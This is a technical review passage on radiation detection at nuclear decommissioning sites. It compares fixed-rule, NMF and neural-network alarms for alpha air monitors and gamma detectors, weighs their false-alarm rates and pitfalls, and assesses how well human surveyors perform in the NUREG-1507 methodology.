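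A monitor that reacts to dust in this way may still have passed its official tests. Ratsirahonana (2019), of France's atomic energy commission, explains in *Évaluation par le radioprotectionniste des performances des moniteurs de la contamination radioactive* that a recognised laboratory tests each new type of monitor at the manufacturer's request, and the report belongs to the manufacturer alone. Radioactive aerosols are difficult and expensive to produce, so the laboratory tests only a few of the monitor's settings, generally chosen by the manufacturer, under closely specified air conditions. In use, both the settings and the air are usually different, and the licensee's radiation protection staff have to judge for themselves how well the monitor performs.

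Monitors differ in accuracy even under standard conditions. Dougniaux reports that in tests with caesium-137 at 50 Bq per cubic metre, one monitor's reading stayed within 20% of the true value, but the reading from another, which had a moving filter, did not.

### Corrections without training data

Engineers can improve the subtraction in several ways without a neural network. One is peak fitting, in which software fits a curve to each polonium peak, including its tail, and calculates how many counts the tail adds to the plutonium range. According to Dougniaux, the peaks must keep a constant shape and there must be enough counts for a reliable fit. Dust changes the shape of the peaks, and a monitor that has to sound an alarm within minutes may not collect enough counts.

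Linear deconvolution treats the measured spectrum as a sum of known spectra and solves for the amount of each. Developers at the Italian company ELSE Nuclear and the research agency ENEA used it in a portable monitor for emergencies, described in *A portable aerosol monitor with a novel linear deconvolution algorithm* (2023). Such methods generally require the component spectra in advance, so changes caused by dust are likely to be a problem here too.

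Alpha-beta coincidence relies on time as well as energy. Polonium-214 forms when bismuth-214 emits a beta particle, and half of the new atoms emit an alpha particle within 164 microseconds. Plutonium's alpha particles do not follow a beta particle in this way. When a monitor registers a beta particle and then almost immediately an alpha particle, it can discard the pair as natural. Thoron, another natural form of radon, produces a similar pair, in which half of the alpha particles follow within 300 nanoseconds.

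Dust on the filter does not change these delays. However, Dougniaux estimates that the method removes only about 25% of radon events. The detector misses many of the beta particles, which fly off in all directions. A more basic limitation is that the method cannot recognise polonium-218, which contributes most of the natural counts in the plutonium window. Polonium-218 forms directly from radon by alpha decay, with no beta particle just before it.

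In *Detection limit variation against coarse aerosol during airborne contamination measurement with CAM*, Dougniaux and Hoarau (2022) attribute false alarms mainly to a wrong detection limit. The monitor's algorithm sets the limit below the lowest activity it can detect in a dusty spectrum. They compared this limit with one calculated from the radon products and the properties of the dust. The new calculation was significantly better, covered a wider range of dust, and allowed them to define where false alarms occur, which is in the gap between the two limits. Hoarau, Dougniaux and François Gensdarmes had patented a monitoring method on this basis in 2021.

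This correction deals with the cause, and a technician can still follow the calculation. However, it requires information about the dust, which the alpha detector does not measure directly. Mohamed Dahi M'Hayham, a doctoral student at IRSN from 2023, set out to combine small dust sensors with simulated alpha spectra. The project summary in IRSN's *Livret des thèses 2024* (2024) lists several difficulties, including the need to simulate both the structure of the deposit and the path of each alpha particle through it. The response of silicon detectors to alpha particles also needed more study before M'Hayham could attribute the remaining errors to dust.

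### Neural networks for alpha spectra

In the table above, dust and plutonium produce the same net count, but their full spectra would look different. Plutonium adds a bump near 5.2 MeV without changing the polonium peaks, while dust only stretches the tails of both polonium peaks. The four-window formula reduces the spectrum to four totals, whereas a neural network can use all of it.

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States trained two kinds of neural network to sort spectra into four classes: background alone, or background with uranium-235, plutonium-239 or americium-241 (Woldegiorgis, Grimes and colleagues, 2020, *Artificial neural network based isotopic analysis of airborne radioactivity measurement*). They made the examples by adding sources to measured backgrounds. The amounts were fractions of the derived response level, the concentration at which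 American guidance calls for protective action early in an emergency.

At 1% of that level, the better network detected the sources with an average probability of 95% and a false-alarm probability of 1%. For weaker sources, down to a quarter of that amount, it detected more than 80% with less than 7% false alarms. Where the background gave few counts, the detection probability was at least 93% and the false-alarm probability was below 0.25%. These are good results for an emergency team identifying a material without first calibrating its detector. But if a network with a 1% false-alarm probability were used as a permanent alarm and analysed one spectrum a minute, it would give about 14 false alarms a day.

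Arthur Roblin, Grégoire Dougniaux, Jean Baccou and Santiago Velasco-Forero designed the network for dismantling sites. They work at the engineering school Mines Paris and at ASNR, the authority France created in 2025 by merging its nuclear regulator with IRSN. Roblin produced the early results that Dougniaux called "amazing" in 2024. *Interpretable neural network for airborne alpha radioactivity monitoring in decommissioning sites conditions* (Roblin, Dougniaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network uses the raw measurement to determine whether artificial alpha emitters are present, even in unusual air.

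Real plutonium releases are rare, and causing them deliberately to collect training data would be unsafe. Roblin and colleagues therefore wrote a program to generate semi-synthetic data, which combine measurement with simulation. A simple version would add a simulated plutonium peak to a spectrum measured in dusty air containing radon. The developer would then know exactly how much plutonium each example contained and could produce as many examples as needed.

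With this approach, a network also learns any mistakes in the simulation. These could easily happen, since IRSN's model of dust as an even layer used the right mass of the right material and still gave the wrong spectrum. Testing the network on more spectra from the same program would not reveal such mistakes. Developers would need to test it on measured spectra that were not used in training, preferably from several sites and with different kinds of dust.

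Roblin and colleagues call the "black-box" nature of neural networks a major obstacle to using them for nuclear safety. They have added several features to make their network easier to understand, including a tool that displays how it classifies a spectrum. A technician might use this tool to see whether an alarm depended on counts near 5.2 MeV, where plutonium appears, or on an irrelevant part of the spectrum.

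Another feature is a constraint on how the output may change. A function is isotonic in an input if raising that input, with everything else unchanged, can never lower the result. For a network f with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, being isotonic in x₁ means:

if x₁ ≤ x₁′, then f(x₁, x₂, …) ≤ f(x₁′, x₂, …)

If x₁ is the count in the plutonium window, more counts there can never reduce the alarm score. The four-window formula already has this property because R1 has a plus sign, but an ordinary neural network may not. A common way to guarantee it is to allow no negative weights on any path from x₁ to the output and to use only units whose output never falls when their input rises.

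*Explainable Deep Learning Model for Radioactive Contamination Detection in Atypical Atmospheric Conditions*, an earlier conference abstract by Roblin, Baccou and colleagues (2025), describes an isotonic network. The group's September 2025 abstract describes a partially isotonic network, which imposes the rule only where physical knowledge supports it. A partial constraint makes sense for this problem because more counts in the polonium-218 peak, with the plutonium window unchanged, should make plutonium less likely. Both abstracts warn that such constraints can make the network less accurate.

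The isotonic rule provides only a limited guarantee. A network that never sounded an alarm would satisfy it, since its score would never fall. The guarantee also applies only when everything else stays the same, which is seldom the case at a dismantling site. If a worker sweeps up dust that contains plutonium, the counts in the plutonium window rise while the polonium peaks become distorted. A network that had learned to treat distorted peaks as a sign of a false alarm could then fail to sound an alarm without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the training data have to include many dusty spectra both with and without plutonium, and the developers have to report the misses for the two kinds of air separately.

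Roblin and colleagues also calibrate the network's output so that people can read it as a probability. In a calibrated system, about 80% of the spectra scored 0.8 contain artificial alpha emitters. Developers usually check this on data held out of training and adjust the scores until they match the observed frequencies.

Such a probability depends on how common plutonium is in the calibration data. Suppose half of the calibration spectra contain it and the network gives one spectrum a probability of 99%. The evidence then favours plutonium by 99 to 1. At a site where only one spectrum in 100,000 contains plutonium, the same evidence implies a probability of about 0.1%. An operator who read "99%" on the display would be badly misled, although the network was correctly calibrated for the data used. The developers can convert the figure if they know how often plutonium appears in spectra at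 the site, but real releases are so rare that any estimate will be rough.

Finally, the group analyses the uncertainty of the network's output, taking several sources into account. In a monitor, these could include random scatter in the counts and the limits of the training data. The analysis might help an operator tell a spectrum with a borderline result from one with a clear result. Uncertainty is harder to estimate for a kind of dust that neither the measurements nor the simulation covered.

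Roblin and colleagues say that their network detects artificial alpha emitters accurately, but neither abstract gives a false-alarm rate or a miss rate. As of December 2026, no full paper or thesis with these figures appears to be public. The public evidence therefore does not show how much better the network is than the four-window formula, or whether it is better than the dust-aware correction from the same laboratory. The ICARE experiments suggest a direct comparison. Researchers could run all three methods on the same measured spectra from clean and dusty filters, some with known amounts of plutonium, set each method to the same false-alarm rate and count the misses.

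## Tests of learned gamma-ray and area-monitor alarms

Researchers have published more test results for learned alarms on gamma-ray detectors than on air monitors. Many of these researchers work on finding lost or stolen radioactive sources in cities. They share test data and report how many sources an algorithm finds at a stated false-alarm rate. They have difficulty with background radiation, which changes with the weather and from one street to the next. Dust on a filter is not a problem for them because gamma rays pass through it.

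Most of the detectors contain a crystal of sodium iodide. A gamma ray that hits the crystal makes it flash, and the brightness of the flash indicates how much energy the ray left in it. In the resulting energy spectrum, caesium-137 gives a peak at 662 thousand electronvolts (keV), and cobalt-60 gives two, at 1,173 and 1,332 keV. Rays that leave only part of their energy in the crystal add a broad slope at energies below each peak.

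### Radium particles in contaminated ground

Military, industrial and pharmaceutical uses of radium have contaminated land in many places. The most dangerous contamination is often a small, intense "hot" particle buried in the soil. In *Remediating radium contaminated legacy sites* (2015), Varley, Tyler and colleagues tested alarms for finding such particles. They recorded the background in the field with two handheld detectors, one sodium iodide and one lanthanum bromide, and added simulated particle signals to the recordings at random. They compared neural networks and support vector machines, which learn a boundary between two classes of examples, with alarms based on the total count.

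A neural network with the sodium iodide detector did best. On average, it could detect a particle 10 cm deeper than the conventional alarms could, or one with half the activity at the same depth. The test used real background data, which is a strength because soil varies in ways that are hard to simulate. But the conventional alarms ignored the energy of the gamma rays, so some of the gain may come from using the spectrum, which a fixed rule could also do.

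A year later the group turned from alarms to surveys. Varley, Tyler and colleagues (2016), in *Mapping the spatial distribution and activity of 226Ra at legacy sites*, used machine learning to estimate how much radium was in the ground, how deep it lay and how far it spread. A mistake on such a map is easier to correct than a missed alarm, since someone can take a soil sample before acting on the map. Most later work on alarms has concerned street corners and moving vehicles.

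### Background as a sum of components

The method that newer algorithms have to beat is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). It treats every background spectrum as a sum of a few basic spectra in varying amounts. Gamma rays from the soil and from the air do simply add up in the detector, and none of the amounts can be negative. The method works as follows:

1. The detector records many background spectra, typically one a second. Each becomes a row in a table X, with a column for each energy band.
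2. A program looks for a short list of component spectra, V, and a table of amounts, A, so that X ≈ A × V. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them until the sums match the measured spectra as closely as possible.
3. The developers repeat this with different numbers of components. They keep the version that scores best on a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra components.
4. For each new spectrum, the program finds the mixture of components that fits best and calculates the remaining misfit.
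5. It then adds the known spectrum of a source, such as caesium-137, and fits again. If this improves the fit by more than a set amount, the alarm sounds.

With x for the measured count in an energy band and m for the count in the fitted mixture, the misfit is:

L = sum over all bands of (m − x × ln m)

alarm score = 2 × (L for background alone − L for background plus source)

An example with invented numbers and only three energy bands shows the advantage over a total count. Suppose training has produced a ground component, with counts in the low, middle and high bands in the proportion 6:3:1, and a radon component, with counts in the proportion 2:1:2. The table gives average counts, without random scatter.

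| Spectrum | Low | Middle | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry weather | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Rain | 700 | 350 | 200 | 1,250 |
| Dry weather with a source | 600 | 420 | 100 | 1,120 |

At the threshold Bandstra and colleagues chose for street corners, 3.978 standard deviations, the total-count alarm would sound above 1,126 counts. It would therefore go off in the rain and miss the source. NMF fits the rain exactly, as 100 parts of ground and 50 of radon. It cannot fit the source, because both components, and therefore any mixture of them, have half as many counts in the middle band as in the low band. The closest mixture has 672, 336 and 112 counts in the three bands, which gives an alarm score of 28.8.

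*Real-time, Adaptive Radiological Anomaly Detection and Isotope Identification Using Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Jones, Bandstra and colleagues, 2025) uses an alarm threshold of 21.6 in its examples. Statistical theory predicts that, when there is no source, the score for a single source template will exceed this threshold about once in 600,000 spectra. With about twenty templates and one spectrum per second, this comes to about one false alarm every eight hours. The prediction holds only while the components still describe the background.

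An NMF alarm is also learned, but a technician can plot its components and often recognise them, which is harder with a neural network's weights. Recognition is not guaranteed, because different random starting values can produce different components that fit the data equally well.

### Rain and radon

Rain brings down radon decay products, which can raise the gamma background for hours. Bandstra and colleagues trained NMF on 39 hours of data from a detector in Chicago, with an added rule to keep one component as large and steady as possible. The other component then showed the peaks of lead-214 and bismuth-214, the two radon products responsible, although nobody had supplied their spectra. With a third component, NMF also separated lead from bismuth, because the ratio between them changes as they decay.

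Das, Abgrall and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of precipitation-induced radon progeny deposition events using a city-scale sensor network*, applied the method to several such detectors in Chicago over six months. They used one background model for dry periods and another for periods with extra radon. To choose between them, they kept a running total that rose with the rainfall measured by a rain gauge and decayed with lead-214's half-life of 27 minutes. They used the second model while this total stayed above a set level.

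The amount of training data depended on the target false-alarm rate. The dry model used 80 hours of data for a target of one false alarm in 80 hours, and the radon model used 40 hours for one in 40. On the same principle, a licensee who wanted one false alarm per monitor per year would need a year of background data, but few rooms at a dismantling site stay the same for that long.

One rainfall, on 1 December 2023, brought far more radon than its volume suggested. Das and colleagues think the air had picked it up over uranium-rich ground in Wyoming a few days earlier. The model fitted the spectrum well at the peak but less well as the radiation fell, when it gave unwanted alarms for radium-226. Das and colleagues suggest training separate models for different kinds of weather, though each would need its own data and would delay the start of monitoring. Radon can also build up without rain,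 for instance when a layer of warm air traps cooler air near the ground. Bandstra and colleagues had to add a separate check for this.

At a dismantling site, the cutting schedule and the log of waste movements are the counterparts to the rain gauge, since both give advance notice of a change in background. A licensee could use them to switch models, but an unlogged drum would then have much the same effect as the rain from Wyoming.

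### A background model that keeps learning

An NMF model trained in one place can give many false alarms in another. Jones and colleagues found this when they trained one on spectra from Washington, D.C., and tested it in rural New Mexico. Their adaptive version keeps the last hour of spectra that caused no alarm and refits its components to them every ten minutes, which takes about 20 seconds. It also gave many false alarms at first, but fewer after it had refitted its components to local data. During a 25-hour recording that included rain, it gave far fewer false alarms than the fixed version.

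The program could learn a real source as background. When an alarm sounds, it therefore also discards the weaker spectra just before and after, which may contain the source at levels too faint to detect. This doesn't remove sources that never set off the alarm. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that weak sources can enter the background model this way and make similar sources harder to detect later.

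The test used vehicle-mounted detectors and four real sources at six distances, with eight passes at each distance. Every algorithm was set to one false alarm an hour. The test compared adaptive NMF with fixed NMF and with NSCRAD, an older algorithm that compares counts in selected energy windows and updates its background estimate. Adaptive NMF detected man-made sources and depleted uranium from further away than either, but did worse than both on radium-226.

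The poor result for radium follows from the design. Radium's spectrum closely resembles the natural background, so Jones and colleagues added a penalty that makes the program more likely to attribute such spectra to background. This reduces false alarms, and they consider natural materials a minor threat in a search for stolen sources. The undetected radium spectra then enter the stored background and make the next radium source harder to find. An algorithm tuned for city streets would therefore be a poor choice for the radium-contaminated land that Varley and colleagues studied.

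By the same rules, a drum of cobalt-60 waste left beside the detector would keep the alarm sounding, because spectra that trigger the alarm never enter the stored background. A slow build-up of contamination on a floor could stay below the threshold from hour to hour and become part of the background. An instrument meant to protect the people in the room should instead stop alarming for the drum and alarm for the build-up.

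### Simulated city streets and neural networks

Staging real encounters with radiation sources is expensive, so RADAI (Radiological Anomaly Detection and Identification) provides simulated ones. Ghawaly, Archer and colleagues, in *RADAI*, describe it as a large-scale, realistic dataset for developing detection algorithms. It simulates a sodium iodide detector of about 5 by 10 by 40 cm travelling through a city with ten kinds of block, including a park and a tunnel. The dataset has 300 training runs and 300 test runs, each about an hour long, and identifies each source and when the detector passed it. *Synthetic urban gamma-ray spectra for training spectral detection and identification models* (2023), a collection of ready-made spectra from the same project, lists soil, rain, cosmic rays and old caesium-137 fallout as parts of the background.

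The RADAI dataset is deliberately hard. Its designers set the source strengths so that existing algorithms would find about half of the sources at a rate of one false alarm per eight hours. A score of 40% therefore does not mean an algorithm would miss 60% of the sources on a real street.

Jones and colleagues used RADAI to measure how strong a source must be for an algorithm to detect it half the time, at one false alarm an hour. They give the strength as a signal-to-noise ratio, s ÷ √(s + b), where s is the number of counts from the source and b the number from the background. For cobalt-60, adaptive NMF needed a ratio of 3.53, fixed NMF 4.62 and NSCRAD 7.85. For americium-241, the ratios were 5.47, 7.70 and 9.00. Against a background of 1,000 counts, the cobalt ratios correspond to about 118, 157 and 281 source counts. Adaptive NMF therefore needed about a quarter fewer cobalt counts than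 fixed NMF, even though it learned from under three hours of recent data at a time and fixed NMF learned from ten hours.

Neural networks have had more mixed results on the same data. Bachleda, Minar and colleagues (2026), in *Computer vision-based neural networks for radioisotope identification in urban environments*, stacked several successive spectra into each image and trained three kinds of network on the images. The best was a convolutional network, which detects the same local patterns all along the energy scale. They compared it with fixed NMF, and counted a source as detected if an alarm came within 80 seconds of the closest approach.

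| False alarms allowed | Sources detected by the convolutional network | Sources detected by fixed NMF |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one an hour | 43% | 42% |
| Fewer than one in four hours | 21% | 33% |
| Fewer than one in eight hours | 16% | 30% |

The network detected slightly more sources than NMF at the loosest setting but far fewer at the strictest. As the threshold rose, the network lost nearly two-thirds of its detections, while NMF lost less than a third. The network must have scored some stretches of plain background higher than many of the real sources. A developer who published only the first row could truthfully report that the network outperformed NMF.

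The results also depend on the source. At fewer than one false alarm an hour, NMF detected 63% of industrial sources such as caesium-137 and cobalt-60, and the network detected 47%. For nuclear materials such as uranium and plutonium, the network detected 49% and NMF 43%. For natural materials, the network detected 10% and NMF 0.4%. Bachleda and colleagues suggest that templates work best for clear, separate peaks, and that a network can pick up subtler differences in shape. Caesium and cobalt are common at old reactors, so on this evidence a licensee there would have little reason to prefer the network. The comparison does not include the adaptive version of NMF.

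### Area monitors at a research reactor

*Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis, 2025) uses readings from the fixed monitors at PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The reactor has three area monitors, at the pool, the water system and the control area, and a continuous air monitor. These instruments give only count rates, not spectra, so the anomaly-detection algorithm has to rely on how the readings change over time and relative to one another.

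Vasili and colleagues used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a small set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Developers train it only on normal data, so they need no examples of accidents. It should then rebuild normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The team's version calculates attention weights, which show how much each instrument and each second contributed to the rebuilding. They looked for anomalies in these weights instead of in the rebuilding error.

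The training data covered about 50,000 seconds of normal operation from ten reactor runs and included two measures of reactor power. For the test, Vasili and colleagues altered a 300-second recording in three ways. They added drift to one monitor, a 50-second spike to one monitor, and partly overlapping spikes to all four. The weights picked out the altered monitors each time, but for the single spike they were wrong about the first three seconds and the last two. The researchers report this as 95% accuracy, although five seconds is 10% of the spike.

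In the third test, the pool monitor read slightly high at two times. The weights indicated that the first rise was abnormal, because reactor power had not gone up, and that the second was normal, because it had. An operator would reason in much the same way, but a single threshold on the pool monitor could not distinguish the two rises. A dismantling site, however, has no reactor power to compare with. Even during operation, the other monitors at PUR-1 followed reactor power much less closely than the pool monitor did.

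Vasili and colleagues did not set a false-alarm rate or compare the autoencoder with another method, so the test shows only that the weights respond to large, invented changes. They modelled the changes on irregular readings that sometimes occur at the reactor, and describe the altered monitors as erroneous. The autoencoder offers no way to tell whether such a spike comes from a faulty monitor, which needs repair, or a real release, which requires people to leave the room.

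### A simulated caesium release

Rodríguez Fernández, Svinth and Hagen (2025), in *Improvement of Nuclide Detection through Graph Spectroscopic Analysis Framework*, used only simulated data to study a release of caesium through the stack of a nuclear facility. In their scenario, someone removes a filter from the stack and measures it in a laboratory with a germanium detector, which separates energies much more finely than sodium iodide. The study therefore tests filter analysis more than a live alarm.

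The usual method, peak summation, counts the detections around caesium's known peaks and subtracts the background level on either side. The new method treats each detection as a point in a graph, a network of related events. A neural network takes the energies and arrival times of 1,000 detections together and scores how likely each is to come from caesium. The new method identified about 25% of the caesium detections, compared with about 10% for peak summation, and both methods mistook almost no background for caesium. The new method also reduced the smallest detectable activity by about half.

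Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues expected the network to connect decays that follow one another, but found that it was apparently using recent detections to estimate the overall background rate and adjusting its scores to match. The gain is real within the simulation, but it comes from a mechanism its designers had not intended. Somebody would need to test that mechanism directly at a site where background rates jump whenever a waste package arrives.

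The simulated release contained equal activities of caesium-134 and caesium-137, the ratio measured near Fukushima after the accident. Two of the three peaks used in the comparison come from caesium-134, which has a half-life of two years, so only about a thousandth of it remains twenty years after a reactor shuts down. The researchers note that other ratios are easy to simulate, and a licensee with an old plant would have to request such a simulation before it could rely on the factor of two.

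### What carries over to a dismantling site

The tests from 2025 and 2026 differ in how much of the data was real and in whether anyone fixed the false-alarm rate.

| Test | Detector | Background | Source signals | False-alarm rate held fixed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, RADAI | Sodium iodide, moving | Simulated | Simulated | One an hour | Fixed NMF, NSCRAD |
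| Jones and colleagues, road tests | Sodium iodide, moving | Real | Real, on planned passes | One an hour | Fixed NMF, NSCRAD |
| Bachleda and colleagues | Sodium iodide, moving | Simulated | Simulated | Below one in 1, 4 and 8 hours | Fixed NMF |
| Vasili and colleagues | Three area monitors and an air monitor | Real | Invented changes to readings | None | Nothing |
| Rodríguez Fernández and colleagues | Germanium, in a laboratory | Simulated | Simulated | None | Peak summation |

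Modelling the background explicitly and refitting it should carry over well to a dismantling site, where backgrounds change at least as much as in a city. The detection rates probably won't, because almost any cobalt-60 is suspicious on a street, but at an old reactor it may already be in the walls and in the waste packages along the corridor. A model trained there would include cobalt in its background components, and could then fit a new cobalt source as additional background, much as the adaptive version did with radium.

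Real events are scarce even where detectors run continuously. Bandstra and colleagues examined seven months of data from one street detector in Virginia, about 6.2 million spectra of three seconds each. Their software flagged 11,070 as anomalous, many of them from medical isotopes, and they estimate that about 17, less than a minute of data, contained cobalt-60. Planned passes with real sources help, but with only eight passes at each distance, an algorithm that detects the source every time could still have a true detection rate as low as about 70%.

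The false-alarm rates are also far too high for a site. One false alarm in eight hours may suit a search team in a van, but forty fixed monitors at that rate would give about 43,800 a year. At the rate Das and colleagues reached in dry weather, they would still give about 4,400. Given the convolutional network's results, it is risky to assume that an algorithm that leads at one false alarm an hour will still lead at one a month.

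Weak sources do not usually cause urgent gamma alarms. A source that has left its shielding can raise the dose rate many times over, and a fixed-rule alarm on the total count will detect that without a learned method. Learned methods improve detection most where the signal barely exceeds the background, as in surveys of cleared ground or checks on waste, and in those tasks a technician usually has time to measure again.

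The table compares the learned alarms only with older algorithms. In *Data for training and testing radiation detection algorithms in an urban environment*, Ghawaly, Nicholson and colleagues describe a real search as the work of a trained team whose instruments alert them to possible sources, but no such team took part in these tests. A technician who hears an alarm can walk closer, turn the detector, or ask whether a drum has just gone past, and the scores above don't include any benefit from these checks.

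## What operator judgement adds and how well it performs

Operator judgement consists of noticing a signal such as an air monitor's alarm, finding its cause and choosing a response. Each task needs different information. Most measurements of human performance in radiation work concern how well people notice signals, and they come from surveyors who search floors, walls and soil with a hand-held detector.

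### Three tasks in one alarm

Suppose a continuous air monitor sounds in a room where a crew has been scraping concrete for ten minutes.

| Task | Question | Useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Is the count higher than the background can explain? | The count, the energy spectrum, recent readings |
| Finding the cause | Is it plutonium, radon, dust or a fault? | The work under way, neighbouring monitors, a swab from a nearby surface, a second count of the filter |
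| Choosing a response | Should people leave, put on masks or go back to work? | The possible dose, who is in the room, what protection they wear, what a delay would cost |

Once the monitor has detected a rise in activity, a technician can look for the cause using information the monitor does not have. The scraping suggests dust. If readings from a second monitor downwind are also rising, contamination becomes more likely. A swab can show whether alpha emitters have settled on nearby surfaces. A second count of the filter three hours later shows whether the activity is fading, as it would if it came from radon's short-lived decay products. If it is not fading, a laboratory may still have to distinguish plutonium from polonium-210.

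A calculation with invented figures shows how much such checks can add. In the earlier example of forty monitors, 2 of 212 alarms were real, so the odds of a real event are about 1 to 105. Suppose the downwind monitor also rises in 60% of real releases and 2% of false alarms. A rise there multiplies the odds by 30, which brings the probability of a real event to about 22%. Suppose also that a swab finds alpha activity in 80% of real releases and 1% of false alarms. If the swab is positive too, the probability reaches about 96%, assuming the two checks fail independently. The technician gets this improvement from the two extra checks and does not need to interpret the first monitor better than its software does.

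The choice of response also depends on what is at stake. In air at a thousand times the plutonium limit, a worker without a mask would receive about 1.7 mSv in ten minutes, so leaving is sensible even if the alarm has only a 1% chance of being real. On the same evidence, a worker with an air-fed suit and a load hanging from a crane might reasonably lower the load first.

### The listening surveyor in NUREG-1507

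At the end of decommissioning, surveyors scan surfaces for remaining contamination. A surveyor moves a detector slowly over the ground and listens to its clicks, one for each count. If the clicks speed up, the surveyor pauses over the spot and decides whether to mark it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Minimum Detectable Concentrations with Typical Radiation Survey Instruments for Various Contaminants* (NUREG-1507, last revised in 2020) explains how to predict what a surveyor will find. Planners use it with the *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual* (MARSSIM, 2026), in which four US federal agencies describe how to show that a site meets its clean-up criteria.

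The method starts from an ideal observer, an imaginary listener who counts every click and uses the count optimally. The sensitivity index, d′, is the difference between the average counts with and without a source, measured in standard deviations. The planner sets d′ by choosing what share of sources the listener should detect and at what share of clean spots a pause is acceptable. For 95% detection, d′ is 1.38 if pauses are accepted at 60% of clean spots and 3.28 if they are accepted at 5%.

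With b for the average number of background counts in one look and i for the length of the look in seconds:

extra counts per minute needed by the ideal observer = d′ × √b × (60 ÷ i)

A real surveyor does worse. The model treats this as if the surveyor registered only a fraction p of the clicks, called the surveyor efficiency. Missing clicks reduces both the source and the background by the factor p, but the random scatter of the background falls only by √p. The source therefore has to be stronger by a factor of 1 ÷ √p:

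extra counts per minute needed by the surveyor = d′ × √b × (60 ÷ i) ÷ √p

At a background of 10,000 counts a minute, a one-second look contains about 167 background counts, whose square root is 12.9. For a d′ of 1.38, the ideal observer needs 1.38 × 12.9 × 60, or about 1,070 extra counts a minute. A surveyor with an efficiency of 0.5 needs 1,070 / √0.5, or about 1,510, which is 15% of the background. For a common sodium iodide detector held 10 cm above the soil, that increase corresponds to about 0.25 Bq of caesium-137 per gram in a patch of a quarter of a square metre.

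An efficiency of 0.5 has the same effect as halving the time over each spot. If the surveyor moves at half the speed and gets two seconds over each spot, the requirement falls from 1,510 to 1,070, the same as for the ideal observer at full speed. Speed can matter even more with small detectors. According to RadResponder's *Population Monitoring*, a guide to checking people for contamination after an emergency, a modern hand-held probe kept still over a source of 3,700 Bq would probably show over 10,000 counts a minute, but the operator would probably see no change if the probe passed over the same source at more than 15 cm a second.

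The result also depends heavily on how many false pauses the planner accepts. The last row of this table uses the false-alarm probability from the earlier fixed-monitor example.

| Clean spots that cause a response | d′ for 95% detection | Extra counts per minute, ideal observer | Extra counts per minute, surveyor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.38 | 1,070 | 1,510 |
| 25% | 2.32 | 1,800 | 2,540 |
| 5% | 3.28 | 2,540 | 3,590 |
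| 1 in 100,000 | 5.91 | 4,580 | 6,470 |

A surveyor can respond at 60% of clean spots because each pause takes only a few seconds. An alarm that empties a building has to be far more selective, so even a perfect counter would need a source three times as strong (4,580) as the surveyor's first look requires (1,510). This difference reflects the two false-alarm rates and does not show that people hear better than machines.

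Most of the worked examples in the 2020 revision use an index of 2.32, whereas the 1998 edition used 1.38. One table of ready-made values seems not to have been updated. Its footnote gives an index of 2.32 and an observation time of two seconds, but its values fit 1.38. For a background of 10,000 counts a minute, it lists 760 extra counts a minute for the ideal observer, while the formula gives about 1,270. A planner who copied the table would expect to find sources 40% weaker than the stated error rates allow.

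### Where the efficiency figure comes from

The evidence for an efficiency of 0.5 comes from *Human performance in radiological survey scanning*, a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory and the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education. The NRC summarised the study's methods and results in the 1998 edition of NUREG-1507.

In the field tests, researchers hid radioactive sources along a five-metre stretch of indoor wall and in an outdoor area of 20 by 30 metres. Surveyors scanned all of each area and marked on a map where they thought contamination was. Observers noted every pause, and these records showed that surveyors passed over some sources without noticing them and paused at others but then dismissed them. Outdoors, surveyors missed some fairly strong sources, perhaps because they moved the detector too fast. They also differed widely in how readily they paused and marked a spot,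 even when they were about equally sensitive.

The efficiency figure comes from laboratory tests with simulated clicks. Four surveyors listened to short recordings and rated how confident they were that each contained a source. The researchers calculated what fraction of the clicks an ideal observer would have to miss to do equally badly, which gave efficiencies between 0.5 and 0.75. The NRC recommended the lower value for planning because real scanning is harder than listening to recordings of fixed length.

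One comparison suggests that an efficiency of 0.5 may still be too high. With a background of 60 counts a minute and a source that raised it to 180, an ideal observer listening for four seconds would have a d′ of about 3. A typical surveyor reached 2.4 when told when each interval began and ended, and 1.8 when the clicks ran continuously, as they do in a real survey. In this model, efficiency is the square of the ratio of actual to ideal d′, so these results give efficiencies of about 0.64 and 0.36. At 0.36, the surveyor in the example above would need about 1,780 extra counts a minute, compared with 1,510 at 0.5. The lower efficiency comes from one person under one condition, although that condition is the closest to a real survey.

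A further test supports the formula's square-root rule. The researchers varied the background from 60 to 6,000 counts a minute and found that the source strength needed for 75% correct answers grew as the square root of the background. A background of 10,000 counts a minute is somewhat above the range they tested.

### Surveyors against a fixed rule

For the 2020 revision, the NRC reported blind trials that come close to comparing a person with an alarm. Surveyors again searched for hidden sources, outdoors and on indoor block walls, with and without headphones, while their instruments recorded every reading and its position. An analyst then marked each place where the recorded count exceeded the background average by more than three standard deviations.

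Headphones raised the share of sources that surveyors found from 84% to 92% outdoors and from 71% to 79% indoors. Indoors without headphones, the surveyors' 71% was significantly better than the analyst's 58%. In the other three comparisons, the difference between surveyor and analyst could have been due to chance. This is modest support for the surveyors, because if the two were equally good, at least one of four independent comparisons would show a difference this convincing about 8% of the time.

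The analyst had a background measured in the same places before anyone hid the sources, which a real site seldom offers. The analyst also used data collected by a surveyor who was listening to the instrument. When a surveyor pauses over a source, the instrument has time to reach its full reading, which also makes the source easier to find in the records. The statistical tests compared only the shares of sources that the surveyors and the analyst found, without first matching their rates of false detections.

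In many surveys, a person, a vehicle or a drone now carries the detector, and an analyst studies the data later. Fortin, Newburn and colleagues examined this change for the NRC in *Overview of a Methodology for Calculating the A Priori Scan Minimum Detectable Concentration* (2023). They conclude that the surveyor efficiency does not apply to such data, since nobody reacts to clicks during the survey, and that no work had yet measured the remaining human factors, such as uneven speed. Many instruments also record a smoothed count rate, which may not reach its full value when the detector spends less than two to four seconds over a spot.

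The NRC has drafted an additional chapter for NUREG-1507, titled *Minimum Detectable Concentration for Continuously Collected Data*, with a separate calculation for these surveys. Planners may not combine the two methods. A calculation that assumes the surveyor is listening is invalid if the surveyor is told not to listen.

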